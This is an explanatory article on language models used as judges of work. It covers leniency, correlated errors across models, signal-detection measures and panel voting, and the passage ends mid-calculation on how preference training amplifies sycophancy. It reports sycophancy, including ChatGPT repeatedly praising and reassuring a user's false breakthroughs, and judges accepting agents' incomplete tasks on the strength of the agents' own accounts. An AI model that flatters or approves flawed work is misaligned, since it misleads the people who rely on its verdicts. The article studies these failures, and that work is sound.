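# Language Models as Independent Judges of Work: Leniency, Shared Errors and the Need for Human Review

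## What it means for a language model to judge work independently

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them to assess work as well as write it. A student may ask whether an essay is coherent, a mathematician whether a proof has a gap, and a software company whether a code change is safe to release. A language model that assesses work is a model judge, and researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The practice appeals to people because expert reviewers are slow, costly and hard to find, while a model answers in minutes.

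A common mistake among model judges is leniency, the tendency to approve bad work or score it too high. People often guard against mistakes by having a panel of several models judge the same work, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how independent the judges are, and people use the word "independent" loosely.

### What a judge receives and returns

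In the simplest arrangement, a judge works only from what it is given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is the accompanying context (often a rubric, meaning a list of criteria, or a reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two pieces of work, or a written critique. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which contains an instruction, a response and a rubric, and asks for written feedback followed by a whole number from 0 to 4. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), which grades answers to German law problems, receives the task, a reference solution and the answer, with no sign of who or what wrote it. It awards up to 100 points, and 50 is a pass.

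A judge of this kind cannot run the code it is reading or look up a citation, but newer systems add tools for that. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in under a day and for less than a dollar each. It assessed each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), using a Python interpreter to check mathematics and code and a web search to find earlier literature. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The finished review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and the organisers did not replace any human reviewers with the system.

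People have a smaller role in other uses. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, its AI reviewer now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on its site. It posts no comments in 29% of its reviews, which a busy programmer may well take as approval. Authors also use judges privately, before anyone else sees the work. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe a scheme that offered authors AI feedback before a conference deadline and did not share it with reviewers. You and colleagues note that AI developers use judges' verdicts to compare models, filter training data and supply rewards during training. These uses produce so many verdicts that nobody reads most of them.

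### Three senses of independence

A language model judges work independently, in the weakest sense, when it does so in a fresh session. A session is one continuous conversation, and everything in it can influence the model's next reply, including the user's hopes for the work and the model's own earlier praise. In a fresh session, the model sees the work but none of that history.

It is unclear whether withholding the session history makes much difference. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them with and without the history. Song scored the reviews on F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly higher than a second review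 in the original session (21.7%). But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was too close to the fresh-session score to tell them apart once Song had dropped one run with unverifiable records. The model found fewer than three in ten of the planted errors under every condition.

A user who wants more independence than a fresh session provides can use a different model, usually from a different company. Researchers often do this because models tend to favour their own output.

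The most demanding sense is statistical. Two judges' errors are independent if knowing that one judge got an item wrong doesn't help you predict whether the other did. A panel of judges needs this kind of independence. If two judges each miss a fifth of all faults and their errors are independent, only 4% of faults will get past both (0.2 × 0.2).

Two different models can judge work in fresh sessions and still not judge it independently. Suppose 100 medical papers each contain one serious fault, and two models from rival companies read them in fresh sessions. Each model approves 20 of the papers. If their errors were independent, both would approve about four of the same papers, so an editor who rejected every paper that either model objected to would stop about 96. But suppose 20 of the papers treat "no significant difference between the drugs" as proof that the drugs work equally well.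 Both models learned from published text, where this mistake is common, and both approve those same 20 papers. The editor then stops 80, the same number as with one model.

Real models behave more like the second case than the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even across companies, so picking the best models may not be enough to build a good panel.

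Newer judges also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities over fixed answers and writes no text. On the errors where Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The study treated human ratings as the right answers, so oddities in those ratings would also look like shared errors, but they would have to be large to explain the gap.

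Asking the same model again helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) estimated the correlation between errors in repeated votes by the same judge, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On one test, the correlations for Qwen3 judges were between 0.94 and 0.97. Mixing model families still gave a smaller benefit than independent judges would be expected to give, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one panel of nine models was worth about two independent judges.

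Nobody has fully explained why rival models share mistakes, but their developers train them in much the same way. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and picks up most of its knowledge, including common errors. In instruction tuning (or supervised fine-tuning), the developer trains it on example requests with good answers so that it responds usefully. Preference training comes next. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model to give answers that the second model scores higher. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company rewards. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often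 skip preference training where a program can check the answer, as in much mathematics and coding, and instead reward answers that pass the check.

### Right and wrong verdicts

To measure a judge, an experimenter needs work whose quality is already known, either because experts have labelled it or because the experimenter planted the faults. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells. The numbers below are invented and describe a judge that reads 100 good papers and 100 bad ones.

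| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good work** | Rightly accepted: 95 | Wrongly rejected: 5 |
| **Bad work** | Wrongly accepted: 70 | Rightly rejected: 30 |

The acceptance rate for good work is the share of the top row that the judge approves, here 95%. The catch rate is the share of the bottom row that it rejects, here 30%. Neither figure means much alone, since a judge that approved everything would have an acceptance rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero.

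Many judges return a list of criticisms without a verdict. For these judges, the catch rate is the share of known errors they report, and a false alarm is a reported fault that the work does not have. False alarms can cause good work to be rejected, but they also occur in flawed work. A judge may reject a flawed paper for an imaginary fault while missing the real one, and that would count as a success in the table. False alarms are also hard to count. In Song's experiment, a fresh-session review produced an average of 4.5 findings per piece, and 1.4 of these matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real errors that Claude made while writing the pieces.

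The original papers use the word "positive" differently. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts valid work that the judge accepts as a true positive, so the catch rate is its "true negative rate", which was typically below 25% for the judges it tested. For Song, a true positive is a real error that the review reports. A "high true positive rate" can therefore describe a judge that accepts nearly everything or one that finds nearly every error. The terms "wrongly accepted" and "wrongly rejected" avoid this ambiguity.

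A single accuracy figure can mislead because it depends on how much of the test set is flawed. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude 5.5 models grade security reports against checlists, and a report had to pass every check. With one checklist written by a model, the judge caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set that was 90% flawed, but 52%, barely better than chance, on a set split evenly between good and bad reports. The checklist required things the task hadn't asked for, such as advice on how to fix each problem. With checklists the researchers wrote by hand, judges passed 96 to 98% of correct reports, and swapping one Claude judge for another changed the results by only a few points. Agreement with human graders can mislead in a similar way. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary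 and colleagues (2025) found that judges with high percentage agreement could still give very different scores.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty, separates two qualities of a judge. Discrimination is how well the judge tells good work from bad, and the threshold is how much evidence of a fault it needs before it objects. A judge that rejects almost everything is strict because its threshold is low, but that doesn't mean it discriminates well.

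We can model a judge as objecting to a piece of work whenever the apparent evidence of a fault passes a threshold. Bad work shows more of this evidence on average, but there is overlap because some sound work looks odd and some broken work looks fine. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more bad work but also rejects more good work. To catch more bad work while rejecting less good work, the judge has to get better at telling them apart.

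The usual measure of that distance is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance rate for good work) − z(acceptance rate for bad work)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. A judge that accepts good and bad work equally often has a d′ of zero, however strict it is. The threshold is the average of the same two z values, and a higher number means a more lenient judge. Three invented judges illustrate how d′ and the threshold can vary independently; the lenient one is the judge from the table above.

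| Judge | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Strict | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Discriminating | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The strict judge catches 95% of bad work and the lenient one catches 30%, but the strict judge also rejects 70 of every 100 good papers. Its d′ is the same, so it is no better at telling good work from bad and only uses a stricter threshold. That threshold may still be worth having where a missed fault could kill someone and a human can rescue the good work afterwards, but it would be a poor way to choose papers for a journal.

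The distinction between bias and discrimination matters in practice because the easiest way to change a judge is to change its instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether 13 models refused dangerous requests and answered harmless ones under eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. Discrimination changed less, with no consistent direction across models, and depended far more on the model than on the prompt. Refusing a request is a different task from reviewing a paper, and the three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) faced only 28 to 30 requests each. The result therefore doesn't settle whether a tougher prompt improves a judge, but it is a reason to check.

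The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence is as spread out for good work as for bad work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the equivalent assumption for three small models answering factual questions, and it failed in all 42 conditions. When the assumption fails, moving the threshold alone can shift d′ somewhat. A gap as wide as the one between 1.12 and 2.56 would be hard to explain this way, but a small difference in d′ between a very strict judge and a very lenient one is only weak evidence that they differ in how well they tell good work from bad.

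## Fourteen models check feedback on student programs

A programming teacher can have a language model comment on every student's faulty code, but some of the comments will be wrong, and a beginner will have trouble telling which ones. One remedy is to have a second model check the comments before students see them. In October 2025, Jain and colleagues published a test of how well this works.

### Nearly 6,000 labelled comments

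The study began with 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 families, each corrected every program and wrote comments on the lines that needed changing. Each model then judged the comments from all fourteen, including its own. The judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the corrected program, the test results and the comments. The judge was told that the comments came from a teaching assistant and might be invalid. It had to find the student's mistakes, compare them with the corrections, and then classify each comment as valid or invalid, with a reason. In the prompt's worked example, a student who had to swap two values wrote `x, y = x, y`, which changes nothing, and the comment correctly recommended `x, y = y, x`.

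Human experts had already labelled GPT-4's comments for an earlier study. Jain and colleagues had experts label comments from five more models (Claude Opus 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5), which took about 200 hours. The six sets contain 5,973 comments, of which 453, or about 7.5%, are invalid. Most of these (362) give wrong advice, and the other 91 refer to code the student never wrote. The experts accepted comments that only suggested tidier code or explained something that needed no explanation, so the invalid ones were plainly wrong and not just unhelpful.

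Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but accepted the fewest valid comments, 83.8%. Elo ratings, which come from people's choices between pairs of answers, were a poor guide to a model's judgement, since some highly rated models had low catch rates. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen judges. If each judge had caught 25% and their errors had been independent, fewer than 2% would have done so (0.75¹⁴ ≈ 0.018).

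### What an approval is worth when faults are rare

A lenient judge looks better than it is when most of the work is good. If 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones will approve 888 of the 925 valid comments and wrongly reject 37. It will catch about 19 of the invalid ones and approve the other 56. These counts, and the numbers from here to the end of the table, are calculated from the published rates. The judge's accuracy is about 91%, lower than the 92.5% it would score by approving every comment.

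A teacher learns little from such a judge's approval, which raises the chance that a comment is valid only from 92.5% to about 94% (888 out of 944). The teacher learns more from a rejection, which raises the chance that the comment is invalid from 7.5% to about a third, though this means that about two in three rejections are mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as large a share of the bad comments, so it is tempting to call it the better judge. Its d′ suggests otherwise. Assuming bell curves of equal width:

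- Typical judge: d′ = z(0.96) − z(0.75) = 1.751 − 0.674 = 1.08
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: d′ = z(0.838) − z(0.465) = 0.986 − (−0.088) = 1.07

The thresholds are 1.21 and 0.45, so Gemini needs much less evidence to object, but the two judges are about equally good at telling valid comments from invalid ones. Given one valid and one invalid comment, either judge would correctly pick the valid one about 78% of the time.

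A developer could move the threshold further, to the neutral point where the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rate. With the same d′, the judge would then catch about 53 of the 75 invalid comments but wrongly reject about 273 valid ones.

| Judge, per 1,000 comments | Invalid comments caught (of 75) | Valid comments rejected (of 925) | Accuracy | Chance that an approved comment is valid |
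|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Typical judge | 19 | 37 | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 150 | 82% | 96% |
| Neutral threshold, same d′ | 53 | 273 | 70% | 97% |

Compared with the typical judge, the neutral one rejects about seven more valid comments for each extra invalid one it catches. That is a reasonable trade if misleading a student does more than seven times as much harm as withholding a useful comment, or if a teacher has time to review the 326 rejected comments.

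### Majority votes and the four-vote veto

Jain's team mainly wanted judges to estimate what share of a new model's comments are valid, rather than to screen individual comments. A developer needs to know that share before deciding whether to switch to the new model. A judge can estimate it well while getting many individual comments wrong, as long as its wrong approvals and wrong rejections roughly cancel out. The errors the researchers report for their panels are errors in this estimated share.

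The worst estimate by a single judge was 17.6 percentage points too low. That judge put the share for Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, while the experts put it at 92.8%. A majority vote, which counted a comment as valid if at least eight of the fourteen judges approved it, was still off by as much as 14.8 points across the six labelled models. Approving every comment would have done slightly better, with a largest error of 13.5 points.

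Formatting errors caused much of the trouble. Judges sometimes garbled a line number or invented a label such as "partially valid", which made 9.7% of the verdicts unusable. Under the majority rule, a missing vote counted against the comment. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts with approximate text matching, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points. The repaired majority still caught only 19.2% of invalid comments, because each judge rejected so few of them that eight judges seldom rejected the same one.

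The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, under which a comment fails if any four of the fourteen judges call it invalid. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the Singapore group behind the study, describes a vetoed comment as "suspect", which suggests the rule could help decide which comments a person should review. The veto's largest error was 2.8 points on the repaired data, and missing verdicts worsened its results much less than those of the majority vote.

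The veto was much better at estimating the share of valid comments than at filtering out invalid ones. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones, a d′ of about 1.2, so fourteen judges together were only slightly better than one at telling the two apart. Of the 1,000 comments above, the veto would wrongly reject 42 and wrongly approve 52. Because these errors nearly cancel, it would estimate that 93.5% of the comments were valid, only one point above the true share, while approving more than two-thirds of the invalid ones.

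The rule also depends on human labels, although no person votes. Jain's team set the threshold at four objections because that gave the smallest error on comments that experts had labelled. Four might be too few or too many with stricter judges or a different kind of work, and a developer couldn't tell from the votes alone.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

The study's other method accepts that judges are lenient and corrects for it. Let g be the share of a model's comments that are valid, a the judge's acceptance rate for good work, and c its catch rate. The share of comments that the judge approves, P, should then be

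P = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

The first term is the valid comments that the judge accepts, and the second is the invalid ones that it misses. For the typical judge above, P = 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 0.944. Someone who knows a and c can observe P and solve for g. With one judge the solution is

g = (P + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this one-judge version, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978. Jain's team fitted the equation to all fourteen judges and fourteen comment-writing models at once, using 196 observed values of P to estimate 42 unknowns: fourteen values of g and two error rates for each judge.

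The 196 observations cannot determine the 42 unknowns without human labels. A perfect judge reading comments that were 94.4% valid would also approve 94.4% of them, so P alone doesn't show whether the judge is lenient or the comments are good. Adding judges doesn't remove the ambiguity, because raising every model's g together and adjusting the judges' error rates can produce the same approvals. The researchers used human labels to determine the values, penalising solutions that differed from the experts' results and giving errors in the catch rate ten times the weight of errors in the acceptance rate.

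Without any labelled set, the correction's largest error was 15.8 points. One labelled set brought it level with the best panel, and five brought it down to 1.2 points. Calibrating on five of the six labelled sets leaves only one for testing, so this last "maximum" is the error on that one set, averaged over the six ways of choosing it. It isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8 points, which was the worst result among six models. A better benchmark is to ignore the judges and guess that the sixth model's share equals the average of the other five. Going by the published shares, that guess would be off by 2.3 points on average and by 7 points for GPT-4, whose comments were the worst. The correction's average error is smaller, so the judges' verdicts do add something once people have calibrated them.

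The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the comments. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that the rates could vary with the type of error or the model that made it. Small variations matter because the one-judge formula divides by a + c − 1, which is only 0.21 for the typical judge. Suppose that judge accepted 94% of a new model's valid comments, down from 96% of the old ones. If 92.5% of the new model's comments were valid, the formula would estimate about 84%. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies chance errors in the calibration. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the estimate from a judge with the typical rates would be uncertain by roughly 17 points either way, even after experts had labelled 100 valid and 100 invalid comments.

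Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the assumption fails badly. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard test of models' knowledge. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at marking its answers, particularly at rejecting the wrong ones. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, a + c − 1 was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Gemma 3 trailed by 11.5 points in this judge's raw verdicts, and by 21.8 points after a correction that used the same error rates for both models. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but overstated its lead. Such a method requires experts to label some of every new model's work, which is the expense that Jain's team hoped to avoid.

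The correction worked better than this on the student programs, and the test on held-out models is evidence that error rates were fairly stable there. But all six of those models were of a similar generation, and a judge calibrated on their mistakes might do worse with a newer model whose mistakes are harder to see. Even a perfect correction would only estimate how many comments are invalid, without identifying which ones a teacher should remove.

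### Judges that believe a claim of success

A larger and newer experiment found leniency in a very different task, judging whether computer-use agents had done what they were asked. These agents are models that operate software through the mouse, keyboard and command line. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 of their runs on the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled the runs on which the three disagreed, about a quarter of the total. The agents had failed in 57% of the runs, whereas bad comments were rare in the programming study.

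Twenty-seven models then judged each run using its last five screenshots and the agent's written record of its thoughts and actions. Across all the judges, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. Part of this imbalance arose because more runs failed than succeeded. Allowing for that, a judge was still a little more than twice as likely to approve a failed run as to reject a successful one. The gap was far bigger for feedback on student programs, where the typical judge approved 75% of the bad feedback and rejected 4% of the good.

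The most common mistake, about two-thirds of the total, was to accept a task that the agent had left incomplete. In one run the agent had to use the command `git status`. Neither the command nor its output appeared on the screen, but judges gave more weight to the agent's own account than to the missing evidence. Sun and colleagues tested this reliance by removing parts of the record. Changing which screenshots a judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's text lowered it by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts. The text is therefore useful evidence, but when an agent has failed, its text can unintentionally mislead the judge.

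The researchers also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. The table gives results for four judges, with d′ calculated from the published rates under the same equal-width assumption as before.

| Judge | All runs: successes accepted | All runs: failures caught | All runs: d′ | Hard runs: successes accepted | Hard runs: failures caught | Hard runs: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
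| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 2.6 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 2.0 | 30.2% | 77.3% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 2.3 | 90.7% | 17.2% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1% | 54.9% | 2.5 | 97.7% | 2.5% | 0.0 |

On the full set, Qwen3-VL-235B misses nearly half of the failures and looks much worse than Claude Opus 4.8, but its d′ is almost the same. A stricter threshold might close much of the gap. It would not help on the hard runs, where Qwen approves successes and failures at practically the same rate. GPT-5.2 tends to reject too much instead, and is little better at telling them apart. A developer who tested these judges only on ordinary runs could conclude that a judge needs a different threshold when it can barely distinguish success from failure on hard runs.

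Voting helped little here too. A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about a point. Sun and colleagues had more success training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on nearly 100,000 judgements that strong models had agreed on, and then giving it extra practice on failed runs that looked like successes. Its catch rate rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, its acceptance rate for successful runs fell from 98.9% to 86.6%, and its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. Its d′ went from about 2.5 to 2.2, a difference too small to mean much, so the training seems mainly to have moved the threshold. The gain in accuracy was large because most runs in this set had failed. If only 7.5% of the runs had been failures, as with the student feedback, the same change would have lowered accuracy from about 96% to 87%.

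### Newer judges of code that err on the strict side

Some current models show very little leniency when they judge code directly. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, short Python and Java programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement. The models approved about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix the problem. The verdict-only rates correspond to a d′ of about 4.1. In a batch of 1,000 programs with 75 buggy ones, such a judge would catch 74 and wrongly reject 34, so its approval would be strong evidence that a program was correct.

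Progress alone cannot explain the contrast with the student feedback. A comment can identify the right mistake but recommend the wrong repair, whereas a short program either meets its requirement or doesn't. Farrag's results also depended heavily on correct labels. Under the original scoring, the judges appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs when they had to explain and fix, but the tests released with one of the benchmarks had never run their checks. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit. Many of the apparent false alarms were real faults that the benchmark's makers had missed.

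Hardware code produced an even stronger bias towards rejection. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 114 matched pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs, and confirmed every label by simulation. The models made more than five wrong rejections for every bug they missed, and majority voting did not help. Some of their correct rejections rested on false technical claims. On the same designs, the models missed far fewer artificially inserted bugs than real ones. Farrag's buggy programs contained planted defects, so the 1% approved in that study may understate the share of real bugs its judges would approve.

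## Why models lean toward praise

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. The conversation drifted into physics, and when Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed too two-dimensional, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks it helped him build a mathematical theory, praised the ideas as revolutionary, and falsely told him that they had broken the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks, who never finished high school, asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

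DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, reconstructs the episode from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. The delusion ended when Brooks described the theory to Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "approaching 0%". Brooks has since sued OpenAI, as Milton reports in *Man vs. Machine* (2026).

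To test whether Gemini was the better judge, the reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the original conversation and asked each model for the next reply. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from. When Brooks wrote about being obsessed and not having eaten that day, both models confirmed the breakthroughs and suggested eating.

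The reporters attribute Gemini's scepticism to first receiving the whole fantastical scenario in a single message, while ChatGPT had received it piece by piece. That is plausible, but the two models also received different material. Brooks gave Gemini a summary of what the theory could supposedly do, and a list of extraordinary claims is easier to doubt than one small step in an argument. The test shows that models from rival companies can continue the same flattering conversation, but it doesn't establish how much of Gemini's scepticism came from the fresh start.

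Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking. It may have little to do with the leniency of the models that judged feedback on student programs, since no author was waiting for their verdict. Whether the two share a cause depends on where sycophancy comes from.

### What the conversation adds

Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for its opinion, and a controlled experiment suggests that asking makes flattery more likely. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, gave models contributions of known quality, such as a right or wrong answer to a maths problem, from users with different backgrounds. They then compared the praise in each reply with the praise the user deserved:

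excess praise = max(0, P − W)

P is the praise given, and W is the praise warranted, which rises the more the quality of a contribution exceeds what one would expect from that person. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum therefore deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same. The researchers calculated the excess of P over W separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, and combined the three.

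The model received each contribution twice, once alone and once followed by "What do you think?" The table shows the share of replies with excessive praise.

| Model | Contribution alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The subject mattered even more than the question. Claude praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% about economics problems and 0.3% about chemistry problems. Most of the excess praise was for the user's work or conclusions, and much less was for their character. When given the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" interesting.

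Praise also rose only weakly with merit. GPT-5.4's average praise score was 0.43 for the contributions that deserved the least praise and 1.87 for those that deserved the most, while the warranted score rose from 0.04 to 8.12. The warranted scores depend on a curve that the researchers fitted to their own judgements of which praise was excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers who had not been trained in the scheme agreed only moderately with those judgements (about 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The effect of "What do you think?" is less open to this doubt, because the user and the contribution were the same in both conditions.

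Information about the user can have a similar effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models 3,298 messages containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify, and measured how often the models agreed when they should have objected. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this rate in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

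Earlier conversation had a smaller effect, which depended more on its content than its length. A long conversation reflecting a user's personality raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, even when it came from a different user. An equally long series of maths, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.5 points. Without any of these additions, the models inappropriately agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

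These results complicate the advice to start a fresh session. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed part of Brooks's transcript, pointed out that ChatGPT's memory feature can carry material from old conversations into a new one. The feature was on by default in 2025, so a user who wanted an unbiased verdict had to turn it off.

Conversation history can also make a model judge more leniently, even when nobody in the conversation wants praise. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check step-by-step solutions to maths problems that human annotators had already marked as correct or incorrect. Some runs began with a completed exchange in which the model had checked and then repaired a solution to a different problem. Others began with an unrelated exchange of the same length.

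The models raised fewer false alarms after the round of checking and repair than after the unrelated exchange. The reductions were 4.0 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 3.6 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 8.8 for Ministral-3-14B. The effect appeared with all five wordings of the instructions. It seems to be mainly a change of threshold, as Ministral's results show. The first row below is for a conversation with no earlier exchange. The values of d′ and the threshold are calculated from the published rates.

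| Ministral-3-14B | Correct solutions accepted | Faulty solutions caught | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 30.9% | 96.9% | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| After checking and repair | 37.4% | 95.7% | 1.40 | −1.02 |

Across all three models and five wordings, Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no reliable change in d′, although their test could have missed a small one. The extra leniency was useful because Ministral had been far too strict. One of the researchers read 50 of its false alarms and found that 41 were simply wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, the two Qwen models raised far fewer false alarms to begin with. The earlier round still reduced them by about a fifth, but no longer clearly improved overall accuracy.

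The result may not apply to every judge. The researchers excluded two Gemma models whose verdicts barely changed with the framing, and one of those became slightly stricter after the earlier round. The cause of the effect is also unclear. An earlier study by Temkit found that judges drift toward the tone of the preceding conversation, so a round in which the model found an error should make it more critical. But for Ministral, such a round reduced false alarms further. The experiment shows that a judge's threshold can move toward approval even when there is no user to flatter.

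### How preference training could teach agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. If people like answers that agree with them, a model trained on their choices should learn to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They then looked for its source in data on which of two answers people preferred.

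Sharma and colleagues described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which one people had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons not used to fit it, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter language model trained on the same data. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. They sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and models trained to predict their choices sometimes rated the sycophantic answer higher too. The researchers concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy in language models.

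A taste for agreement in the data doesn't guarantee that training will make a model more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it will. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) Take a prompt x in which the user expresses a false belief. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y before this training, and r(x, y) the reward for that answer. Training aims to raise the average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result is

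π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where β is the strength of the training and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with higher rewards become more common, and the effect grows with β.

Now let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The probability of agreement changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the original model's answers. If agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr), Cov is positive and training increases sycophancy. When training is weak, the condition is that agreeing answers earn a higher mean reward than corrections.

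Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time. People choose agreement over correction in 62% of comparisons. Under the standard formula for converting choices into rewards, that gives agreement an advantage of 0.5, so let agreement earn 1.0 and correction 0.5. With β = 1:

- Weight of agreement: 0.4 × e^1.0 = 1.087
- Weight of correction: 0.6 × e^0.5 = 0.989
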